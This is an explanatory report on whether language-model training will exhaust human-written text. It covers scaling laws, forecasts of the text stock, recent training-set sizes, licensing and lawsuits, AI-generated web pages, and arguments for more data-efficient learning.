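# Will AI run short of training data, and could learning more from less replace ever-larger datasets?

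## What do AI models need data for, and what would count as a shortage?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and it produces answers, essays and computer code by picking one fragment after another. Developers train the model by running it over a huge body of text, most of which people wrote and put on the web, and correcting its predictions as it goes. Since 2020 they have increased the size of the models, the computing power and the amount of text together. Companies can buy more chips, but people don't write more text to match. Researchers disagree about whether text will run short and whether models that learn more from less could replace ever-larger datasets.

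### From raw text to a working model

Models process text as tokens, fragments that average about 0.8 of an English word, so a thousand-word article is roughly 1,250 tokens. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. For each token of unseen text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is 2.3. The loss is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. During training, the computer calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the penalty, and makes that change.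 The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and ordinary web pages will do. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Chinchilla, a model that the company DeepMind built in 2022, took about 6 × 10²³.

Commercial developers seldom publish what goes into each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the institute's own family of models. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, which the team drew from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. A short second stage used 100 billion tokens of text richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and raised the smaller model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8.

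After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to answer them more reliably. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team used about 2.3 million worked examples, such as a mathematics problem with its full solution, and then 200,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request.

The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), which used about 105,000 prompts. The data for this stage consist of problems and a way to score answers, and the model writes the answers itself. Suppose it attempts an equation eight times and gets it right twice. A checking program scores the right answers 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes the two right answers more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they beat the average, and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight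 attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the Olmo team filtered out such cases. RL therefore needs problems that can be scored and are of the right difficulty for the model, whereas pretraining needs large amounts of text.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 5.93 trillion tokens and all of its post-training at 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Forecasts of a general text shortage are therefore mostly about pretraining.

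### Why more compute has called for more data

How much text should a model of a given size get? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It has become known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. For example, many words could follow "she opened the". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding training tokens shrinks the second, both with diminishing returns.

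The constants in the original paper's formula imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants give a ratio of about 20. They traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and found that rounding had made the published formula fit even worse. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same formula to small models trained on a newer body of text and got different constants again.

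| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Qin and colleagues | 1.35 | 205 | 16,597 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The individual constants are only moderately reliable (the standard error on the 2,085 is about 1,300), but the main finding is more reliable. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) also recovered the original data and again found that the best model size grows with about the square root of compute, so training tokens grow at the same rate.

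The compute needed for training can be estimated from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about four more, so training takes about 6ND operations in total. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this estimate against a detailed count and found the two within about 10% of each other.

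So with a fixed compute budget, developers must choose between a larger model and more text. Before 2022 they mostly chose the larger model, based on earlier scaling work at OpenAI. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. In the refitted formula, limited size adds about 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited text adds about 0.13. For Chinchilla each adds about 0.08, and the total is lower because the extra text more than offsets the smaller model.

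Enlarging the model without adding text shrinks one term of the formula but leaves the other unchanged. Model and dataset should therefore grow together, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is an empirical rule. It holds for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many current models, including Kimi K3, activate only a fraction at a time. The formula also assumes that every token is new, so repeated text needs other formulas.

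### Overtraining

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Each token the model produces takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so a developer who expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio implies. This is called overtraining, although the model does keep improving. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Ratios in the hundreds or thousands are common in recent commercial models, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

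The refitted constants allow a rough comparison. A model of Llama's size and token count would take about a fifth more training compute than Chinchilla and end at a slightly higher loss, 2.02 against 1.97, but each token it produced would take about a ninth as much compute. (The real Llama 3 trained on different text, so this compares only the effects of size and token count, not the actual models.) Limited text would account for only 0.03 of that model's loss and limited size for 0.17. Qin and colleagues call such training model-bound, meaning that more text would hardly help because the model is too small to make use of it. Overtraining raises the demand for text well above what the Chinchilla rule implies, but developers choose to do it. A developer short of text could instead train a larger model on less text and accept the higher running costs.

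### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

"Learning more from less" can mean needing less text or needing less compute, and a method may improve one at the expense of the other. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran each batch of text through the model twice, once intact and once with random tokens blanked out, and trained it on the errors from both. In experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the benefit equals having about 1.3 times as much unique text. But the second run uses about as much compute as the first. A developer with plenty of fresh text would do better to use that compute to train on twice as many tokens, and the researchers recommend the method only where text is the limit.

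Chinchilla is an example of the reverse. By the refitted formula, a developer following its recipe could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute, using a model of about 47 billion parameters. But training that model would have taken about 880 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as Gopher used. The best-known recent advance in compute efficiency therefore reduced data efficiency, which was a sensible trade while text was cheap.

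### Three things people call a shortage

In forecasts, a "data shortage" may mean that developers have trained on all the usable text, that the amount of text is growing more slowly than compute, or that examples of a particular skill or field are scarce, even if other text is plentiful.

The best documented of these is the slow growth of text relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 1.03 times a year for web text and 4 times a year for pretraining compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the tokens. Five years at those rates would multiply the tokens wanted by 32 and the text on the web by about 1.16. This gap can keep widening for years while unused text remains. The Olmo team left at least a third of its 9-trillion-token pool out of its 2025 pretraining run. How long such reserves last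 depends on the total stock of text, which can't be worked out from growth rates alone.

Text could also run out without compute outgrowing the supply. If training budgets stopped growing just as developers used the last usable page, the next model would need no more text than the last one, and no field would necessarily be short of examples, so running out would be almost harmless. It becomes a serious limit when budgets keep rising, which is why forecasters usually consider the supply of text and the growth of compute together.

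A shortage can also be of a particular kind of example. To train Olmo 3 on programming by RL, Ettinger and colleagues needed problems that came with tests for checking a solution. The web is full of code, but for several of their problem collections they had to use models to rewrite the problems and generate solutions and tests. They kept only the cases where a solution passed more than 80% of its tests. More compute did not cause that gap, and another trillion tokens of ordinary web text would not have closed it. Chinchilla's training showed a milder version of the problem. It went through Wikipedia, a prized source, 3.4 times but covered only 13% of the available code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

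### The two positions

Researchers who argue for using less data say that compute is growing faster than the supply of human-written text, so developers cannot keep increasing both together. They conclude that progress will depend on methods that learn more from each token, and that research should turn to these methods now.

Researchers who argue for more data do so because larger and better datasets, with the compute to train on them, have produced most of the gains so far. They expect this to continue, so they think developers should keep expanding and improving the supply, both from new sources and from text that models generate.

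## How much human-written text is there, and when would training use it up?

The most widely cited estimate of how much human-written text exists comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), all affiliated with the research group Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated the stock of public human-written text, projected the growth of training sets, and calculated when training sets would be as large as that stock. Their revised 2024 forecast gives a median date of 2028 for this.

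"Fully used" here means that a single training run takes in as many tokens as the whole usable stock can supply. Later models can still train on the same text, but developers can no longer give each new model more of it than the last one had.

### Counting the text

The forecast starts from the indexed web, the pages a search engine can find. To estimate its size, the team chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each occurs in a clean sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely across the 100 words, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

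The average web page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation that drew each input from its range of plausible values instead of multiplying the central values.

They estimated the amount of text on the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, from its users rather than its pages. From large platforms' statistics, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that amount by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years.

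| Stock | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model. In one experiment, a model did best when its developers kept only about a tenth of the original Common Crawl text. In another, filtering removed only about 30% of a web collection, and the remaining text still beat collections assembled by hand. Villalobos and colleagues judged from a few such results that 10% to 40% of the text is usable, since there is no agreed measure of quality.

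The last adjustment is for repetition. A model can keep learning from a second or third pass over the same text, and a fitted law for repeated data suggested that this could increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of 3 to 15. The team capped the factor at 5 because reaching 15 would take so many passes that it would be very wasteful.

If a fifth of the 510 trillion raw tokens are usable, that leaves about 100 trillion, which a repetition factor of four raises to an effective stock of about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary of the revised forecast puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. So roughly three quarters of the effective stock comes from expected repetition, and the distinct, usable text amounts to around 75 to 100 trillion tokens.

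### When demand would catch up

To project demand, the team fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0), and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Four years of growth at that rate would bring the largest to about 330 trillion, which is why projected demand reaches the estimated supply around 2028.

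Developers can only use that much text if they can pay for the training, so the team made a second projection from compute. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 and the 6ND estimate of compute together give the best amount of text for a training budget of C operations:

D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 80,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens. The compute projection stays close to the historical trend until about 2030, then slows because chip production, electricity and money limit growth. The final forecast weights the two projections equally, and its 80% interval for the crossing runs from 2026 to 2032.

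Overtraining would use up the supply of text sooner. If developers use five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the same compute processes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and training would use up the supply in 2027. At a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, it would have done so in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought the fivefold case reasonable but regarded extreme overtraining as typical of small models, since it is expensive at the largest scale.

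They didn't expect progress to stop once training had used up the available text. They estimated that a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could keep enlarging the model, with gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. This would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute, and progress would continue at a falling rate for another three to six years. They also thought developers would probably find other kinds of data before then.

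### Why the first forecast said 2024

The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that good training data had to be about half scraped web text and half books, papers and other curated sources, which put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, two findings then raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web text turned out to work better than curated collections, which raised the stock about fivefold, and models could tolerate several passes over their data, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these bring the estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, most of the way to the new figure.

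The first forecast underestimated the stock of good text because it treated one way of selecting good data as a fixed limit. Nobody had found a new store of text before the estimate was revised. The forecast of demand was about right. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire stock of good text in the first estimate. The revised estimate also depends on how good data is selected, and better filters could raise it again.

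### The weakest inputs

An error in the estimated stock of text has a fairly small effect on the date training would use it up, because demand grows exponentially. If demand multiplies by 2.4 each year, doubling the stock delays that date by less than ten months. Villalobos told Nature in 2024 that even a tenfold increase would delay it by only about three years.

The number of indexed pages is the most uncertain input, and its highest estimate is twelve times its lowest. The team took its result counts from Google's API, but Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results for the same words. But if the method favours English-language pages, the true total could be up to 2.25 times higher.

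A recent training run provides a partial check on both the page count and the usable share. Reflection AI released its Beam model in November 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a starting pool of 245 billion web pages, about as many as the forecast assigns to Google's entire index. Removing exact copies left 97 billion. The forecast's usable share refers to text without duplicates, but the forecasters seem to have applied it to the raw total, apparently with no separate allowance for copies. This would make the stock of text look larger than it is, though the error may be small because Google probably removes many copies from its index already.

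At the forecast's average page length, those 97 billion pages would hold about 170 trillion tokens. Beam's final training mixture kept roughly 9 trillion tokens of web text, or about 5%, which is half the forecast's lowest estimate of the usable share. Some of the other 95% may also have been usable, since Reflection AI was planning a run of about 24 trillion tokens and could be selective.

The Beam team also found that standard web filters remove good material. They first sorted pages by subject and wrote separate filters for mathematics, code and science. In a test on the technical web text they had kept, the standard filters would have removed 80% to 88% of it, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. The usable share therefore depends a good deal on the filter, as the revision of the 2022 forecast already suggested.

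Estimates of private text are rougher still. Villalobos and colleagues worked out how much text users had written on a few platforms and divided each amount by the platform's share of web traffic. Facebook implied a total of 3,000 trillion tokens and Instagram 580 trillion, while Reddit, a public site that they included as a check, implied only 140 trillion. The average they took was 760 trillion. Messaging apps might add more than 1,000 trillion. (That figure is probably too low by their own ratio: they turned an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7.)

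The team doubted that developers would ever use much of this text, because the messages are private, probably low in quality, and split among rival companies. They estimated that even if one developer obtained all of it, training would run out of text only about a year and a half later.

The growth of the web is also hard to estimate. By the word-count method, Google's index has not grown steadily over a decade, although people keep publishing new pages. Old pages disappear (studies put the rate between 2% and 16% a year), and Google may deliberately limit the size of its index. The number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year. The team settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year for the text as a whole. Raising the upper figure from 10% to 20% for a full decade would multiply the final stock by about 2.4, which is about how much demand grows in one year.

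### Training sets since the forecast

The published sizes of newer training sets can now be compared with the projected line, but the figures don't all count the same thing. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 downloadable models and groups of models. Developers stated the amount of training data clearly enough to meet the audit's standard for 37 of them, but met that standard for the mix of subjects in only three and the mix of languages in only two. The sample didn't include the most powerful closed models, whose developers often publish no total.

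The number of tokens used to train a model can count the same text more than once. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were distinct. On average, it repeated code 2.3 times and English web text 1.5 times, but used only about 70% of the non-English web text that had passed its filters. Because a developer can repeat its preferred sources while leaving other text unused, repetition alone doesn't show that the web's supply of text has been used up.

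Totals can also include text that no person wrote. Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, and the company's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its pretraining collections, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens for the 19.7-trillion-token training set of its Korean model Solar Open, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic text among the sources of another Korean model's training data but gives no amount.

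Some developers train on the same text, so adding up the totals for several models would count much of the text more than once. For example, about 70% of the corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) came from collections that the chip company Nvidia had published. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is unusually open about its sources and lists the individual datasets behind the model Soofi S. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives only totals, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of two models and 33 trillion for the larger.

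The table compares these totals with a trend line that starts at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. The 2024 and 2025 sizes come from Epoch AI's dataset list, and the 2026 sizes come from the technical reports.

| Year | Projected (trillion tokens) | Largest disclosed | Other disclosed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | Qwen2.5: 18 | Llama 3.1: 16; DeepSeek-V3: 15 |
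| 2025 | 24 | Qwen3: 36 | Llama 4: 30; GLM 4.5: 23; Kimi K2: 16 |
| 2026 | 58 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 | Soofi S: 27; Beam: 23.8; Solar Open: 19.7; Trinity Large: 17; Motif 3: 12.5; A.X K2: 8.2 |

Disclosed training datasets were larger than projected in 2025, but their sizes then stopped growing. The largest disclosed for 2026 is a little over half the projected size. From 2024 to 2026, the largest disclosed size grew by a factor of about 1.35 a year. If that pace held, datasets would not reach the size of the stock of human-written text until the 2030s.

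Epoch AI has since estimated that language datasets grow 3.7 times a year, well above the 2.4 in the forecast. But that estimate includes years of much faster growth, because its list goes back to 2010, when some models trained on less than a million words. It also misses the recent pause, because the list ends in August 2025. The list does contain one far larger entry, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That figure looks like an estimate from compute, since the smaller model OpenAI released the same day is listed at 23 trillion.

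The largest training runs may still be close to the forecast trend. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute formula gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth as much. Most companies that publish their data sizes don't have the biggest budgets. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, budgets would grow from Grok 4's level to the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of the forecast crossing in just under three years, so the compute side of the forecast is roughly on schedule.

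More of that compute now goes to training that needs little new text, such as reinforcement learning. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips in under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. The forecast calculated demand for human text from all training compute, which was a fair approximation in 2024 but now overstates the demand.

### Blocking, licences and lawsuits

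The forecast counts text whether or not its owners allow training on it. Websites can publish a file asking particular crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) to stay away, or forbid AI training in their terms of use. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, measured how common these restrictions had become in three widely used web collections. Nature reported that sites had restricted less than 3% of the tokens from the best and most heavily used sources in 2023, and between 20% and 33% a year later.

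The forecast implies that if developers lost a third of all usable text, training would use up the supply about half a year sooner. The harm could be greater in practice because the restrictions affect the best sources. But companies that copied those sites before 2023 still have the text, and crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file. Blocking mostly hurts newcomers, though it also cuts everyone off from new writing.

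Site owners have also begun to set more specific conditions on how AI systems use their text. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools look up passages in selected books but doesn't allow training on them. Owners can increasingly set different rules for crawlers that serve search, training and AI agents, and one system, still in a closed trial, responds to a crawler's request with a price. If such markets spread, more text will be available to companies that can pay. Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, expects academics to suffer most.

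Courts have not yet settled how much developers owe for text they have already taken. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. AI companies argue that learning from published text is fair use, the exception in American copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. In June 2025 a federal judge in California accepted that argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic* for books Anthropic had bought, but not for the pirated copies it had kept in its library.

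Buying books is one lawful way to get text that was never on the web. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 Chinese report on AI companies buying up used books, describes single orders of between a thousand and a million volumes. Books in a sample that Villalobos and colleagues examined averaged about 140,000 tokens, so a million books would supply about 140 billion, or about 0.6% of what Beam trained on. Used books can improve a training set, but they will hardly affect when text runs short.

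### Pages that models wrote

AI now writes some of the text being added to the web. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center ran a detection program on almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more than a third did. The program flagged about 1% of commercial pages from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the total.

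AI-generated text is concentrated on commercial sites. In Pew Research Center's samples from early 2026, its share was about 9% for .com addresses but only about 1% for .edu and .gov. Pew notes that its samples probably under-represent sites with paywalls or logins. The firm Graphite, which counted only articles of at least 100 words, got a higher figure. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports Graphite's finding that about half of new articles have been AI-generated since early 2025, with no further rise.

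Machine-written pages affect the forecast mainly by lowering the growth rate of human-written text. Almost all the text that crawlers collected before late 2022 is human-written. But if models write a third of new pages, a web that grows 9% a year gains only about 6% in human writing, and developers have to filter more to find it.

### Languages with little text

A worldwide total is of little use to a developer who needs text in one language. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes a new 3.3-billion-token collection of Armenian news and compares it with three existing Armenian web collections, the largest of which has 5.8 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that largest collection suits a model of about 290 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Armenian text is already scarce, whatever happens to the global stock in 2028. Korean has far more text, but the *Solar Open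 Technical Report* still calls the scarcity of good Korean data a fundamental challenge, and synthetic text made up as much as 64% of the mixture in later phases of Solar Open's training.

Chinese makes up a small share of the web, given how many people write it. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites figures from the web tracker W3Techs showing that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If the same share held for tokens, the indexed web would contain about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which perhaps 1.3 trillion would be usable. This is a rough guess, since a language's share of web content may not match its share of text.

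Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with outside developers. Publishers have also started to ban AI training on their work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked national training datasets by 2028, for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. These datasets could help with specialised tasks, but they would do less to replace the everyday writing in closed apps.

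The shortage has not kept Chinese companies from assembling large training sets. Alibaba's Qwen3, with 36 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 33 trillion, have the largest disclosed totals for 2025 and 2026. If the estimate of usable Chinese text is even roughly right, most of those tokens must be code, text in other languages, or repeated or synthetic data. A model can carry over much of what it learns about mathematics or programming from one language to another, but this is harder for local law, idiom and current affairs, which people write about mainly in Chinese.

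## Why do some researchers argue for less data rather than more?

The argument for learning from less data is older than the worry that text will run out. In *The Future of AI Will Be About Less Data, Not More*, Wilson, Daugherty and Davenport (2019) told companies that over the next five years AI would rely less on "bottom-up big data" and more on "top-down reasoning" of the kind people use. They argued that systems dependent on large datasets handled rare cases poorly, such as a child in an odd Halloween costume weaving across the street after dusk, and that many companies didn't have enough data to train such systems.

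### What the early advocates had in mind

Their lead example came from Vicarious, a start-up whose program could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. It read them with almost 67% accuracy after five examples of each character, while a conventional neural network needed a training set 50,000 times as large. Wilson and colleagues also credit the program with 300 times better data efficiency, a figure Vicarious gives for a different test, reading text in photographs. The company got these results by building general assumptions about images into the program, on the theory that evolution equips the brain in a similar way.

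A Siemens gas turbine would have had to run for a century to produce enough data for conventional machine learning, so two of the company's researchers used methods that need little data. Their system continuously adjusts the combustion to limit emissions and wear.

Greco, Polonioli and Tagliabue, in *Less (Data) Is More*, made a similar case in the same year and worked through how a program can learn a word from two examples. Suppose an employee asks a company's payroll chatbot about tax forms "for externals", a term that only this company uses. The bot lists a few names and asks which of them is an external, and the employee picks John, a contractor. The bot already has a chart of the company's concepts, in which contractors are one kind of supplier. Say there are 12 suppliers, 4 of them contractors. If "externals" meant all suppliers, John would be one possible example out of twelve, but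 if it meant contractors he would be one out of four. His name therefore favours "contractors" by 3 to 1, and a second contractor's name raises that to 9 to 1. (The full method also gives each meaning a starting probability, which is higher for more distinctive concepts.)

Both programs need few examples because people gave them knowledge in advance. Someone has to draw up the chart of suppliers before the chatbot can learn anything from John. That is feasible for a payroll office, but much harder for an assistant that has to handle any subject.

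Greco and colleagues also had business reasons for wanting less data. Privacy law was making large collections riskier to hold, and even companies with plenty of data have little for many tasks. In online shops, for instance, more than half of searches use rare wording. Eyal Balicer, a cyber-security executive at the bank Citi, adds in a VentureBeat opinion piece that a system trained on all available data may learn coincidental patterns that hide the ones that matter.

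### How the 2019 forecast turned out

When the five years ended in 2024, the field was using more data instead of less. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites Epoch AI's finding that language datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, a roughly thousandfold increase in five years.

More data also solved the problems that early advocates of less data had thought it couldn't. Greco and colleagues pointed to the Winograd challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Neural networks had matched people at recognising images within four years, but after a similar period they were still far from human accuracy on these sentences. By the end of 2019, models pretrained on large bodies of text were getting more than 90% of them right. Any current chatbot can reliably answer whether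 socks put in a drawer will still be there tomorrow, but Wilson and colleagues quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that no deployed system could at the time.

Wilson and colleagues were right that AI would gain common sense and spread into many more kinds of work, but wrong about how it would happen. Their mistake is good evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge for general-purpose systems, but weaker evidence against the methods researchers are looking for now, because those are supposed to learn from raw data without anyone drawing a chart first.

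### Data efficiency as the central problem

Albert Gu, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is chief scientist of Cartesia AI, accepts that scaling worked remarkably well. But in *More learning, less data*, he argues that it may be reaching diminishing returns as new sources of text run out. People become reasonably intelligent on a tiny fraction of the data a model uses, so he reasons that a more efficient combination of learning algorithm, objective and architecture must exist. He also thinks developers spend most of their effort preparing data because models learn inefficiently, which forces developers to do by hand the sifting that a better learner would do itself. He adds that more efficient models would help people in fields with little data or money.

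Several new companies are working on this problem. One is Flapping Airplanes, which Asher Spector, his brother Ben and Aidan Smith founded in San Francisco in late 2025. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) describes its aim as solving the "data efficiency" problem. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the method of small corrections that nearly all models now use to learn.

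By October 2026 investors valued Flapping Airplanes at $6 billion, four times the January figure, although it had no product on sale. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Asher Spector's thesis that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply". The company is therefore also working on compute efficiency and writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips.

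Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. That target is far more modest than matching Flapping Airplanes' estimate of human data efficiency. Fortune (2026) describes two related ventures. Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs aims to build systems that generate and adapt the data they need while working on a problem, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence focuses on reinforcement learning. Silver's approach would reduce the need for human text but wouldn't necessarily make learning more efficient, since a model can need a vast number of attempts to learn from its own actions.

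### The argument in steps

The current case for less data comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People write a finite amount of text, and the demand from training grows faster than the supply.
2. Many valuable tasks have few examples, however much general text there is.
3. People learn language and most skills from far less data than models use.
4. So developers have more to gain from better learning methods than from collecting more data.

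Forecasts of a shortage support the claim that text is finite, though their dates are uncertain. But finite text is as much a reason to buy private data or have models write new text as it is to develop better learning methods.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved mainly because companies keep buying and generating data for one skill after another. Data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge hire people to turn old documents into polished Word files, or hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write worked examples and the rules for scoring them. During reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. He expects the industry's revenue,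 already billions of dollars a year, to pass $10 billion soon.

If models learned new skills the way people do, most of that spending would be unnecessary. But companies can pay to meet the need, and Patel himself accepts that inefficient training can still be profitable.

The conclusion also depends on the cost of finding a better method. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how much money or time it would take to develop. In the comments on Patel's essay, one reader objected that reproducing that efficiency might take $100 trillion of research, while existing technology will transform the economy anyway. Patel replied that companies are right to keep scaling what works. He values the comparison with people because it helps identify what developers still have to solve.

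### How much less do people need?

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words, or about 260 million tokens. He rounds this to 200 million tokens and says that training sets, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, are close to a million times larger.

A ratio of a million is somewhat high. The ratio is 50,000 for a training set of 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one of 100 trillion. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest totals any developer has disclosed, which gives a ratio of 180,000. Reaching a million would take 200 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Qwen3 used.

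The human figure is uncertain too. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, while Patel's rate implies nearly 12 million. At the lower rates, an 18-year-old would have heard 45 to 160 million tokens, and the ratio would be between about 60,000 and 2.2 million. Counting reading as well would lower the ratio. The gap is very large on any reasonable count, but nobody knows its size to within a factor of ten.

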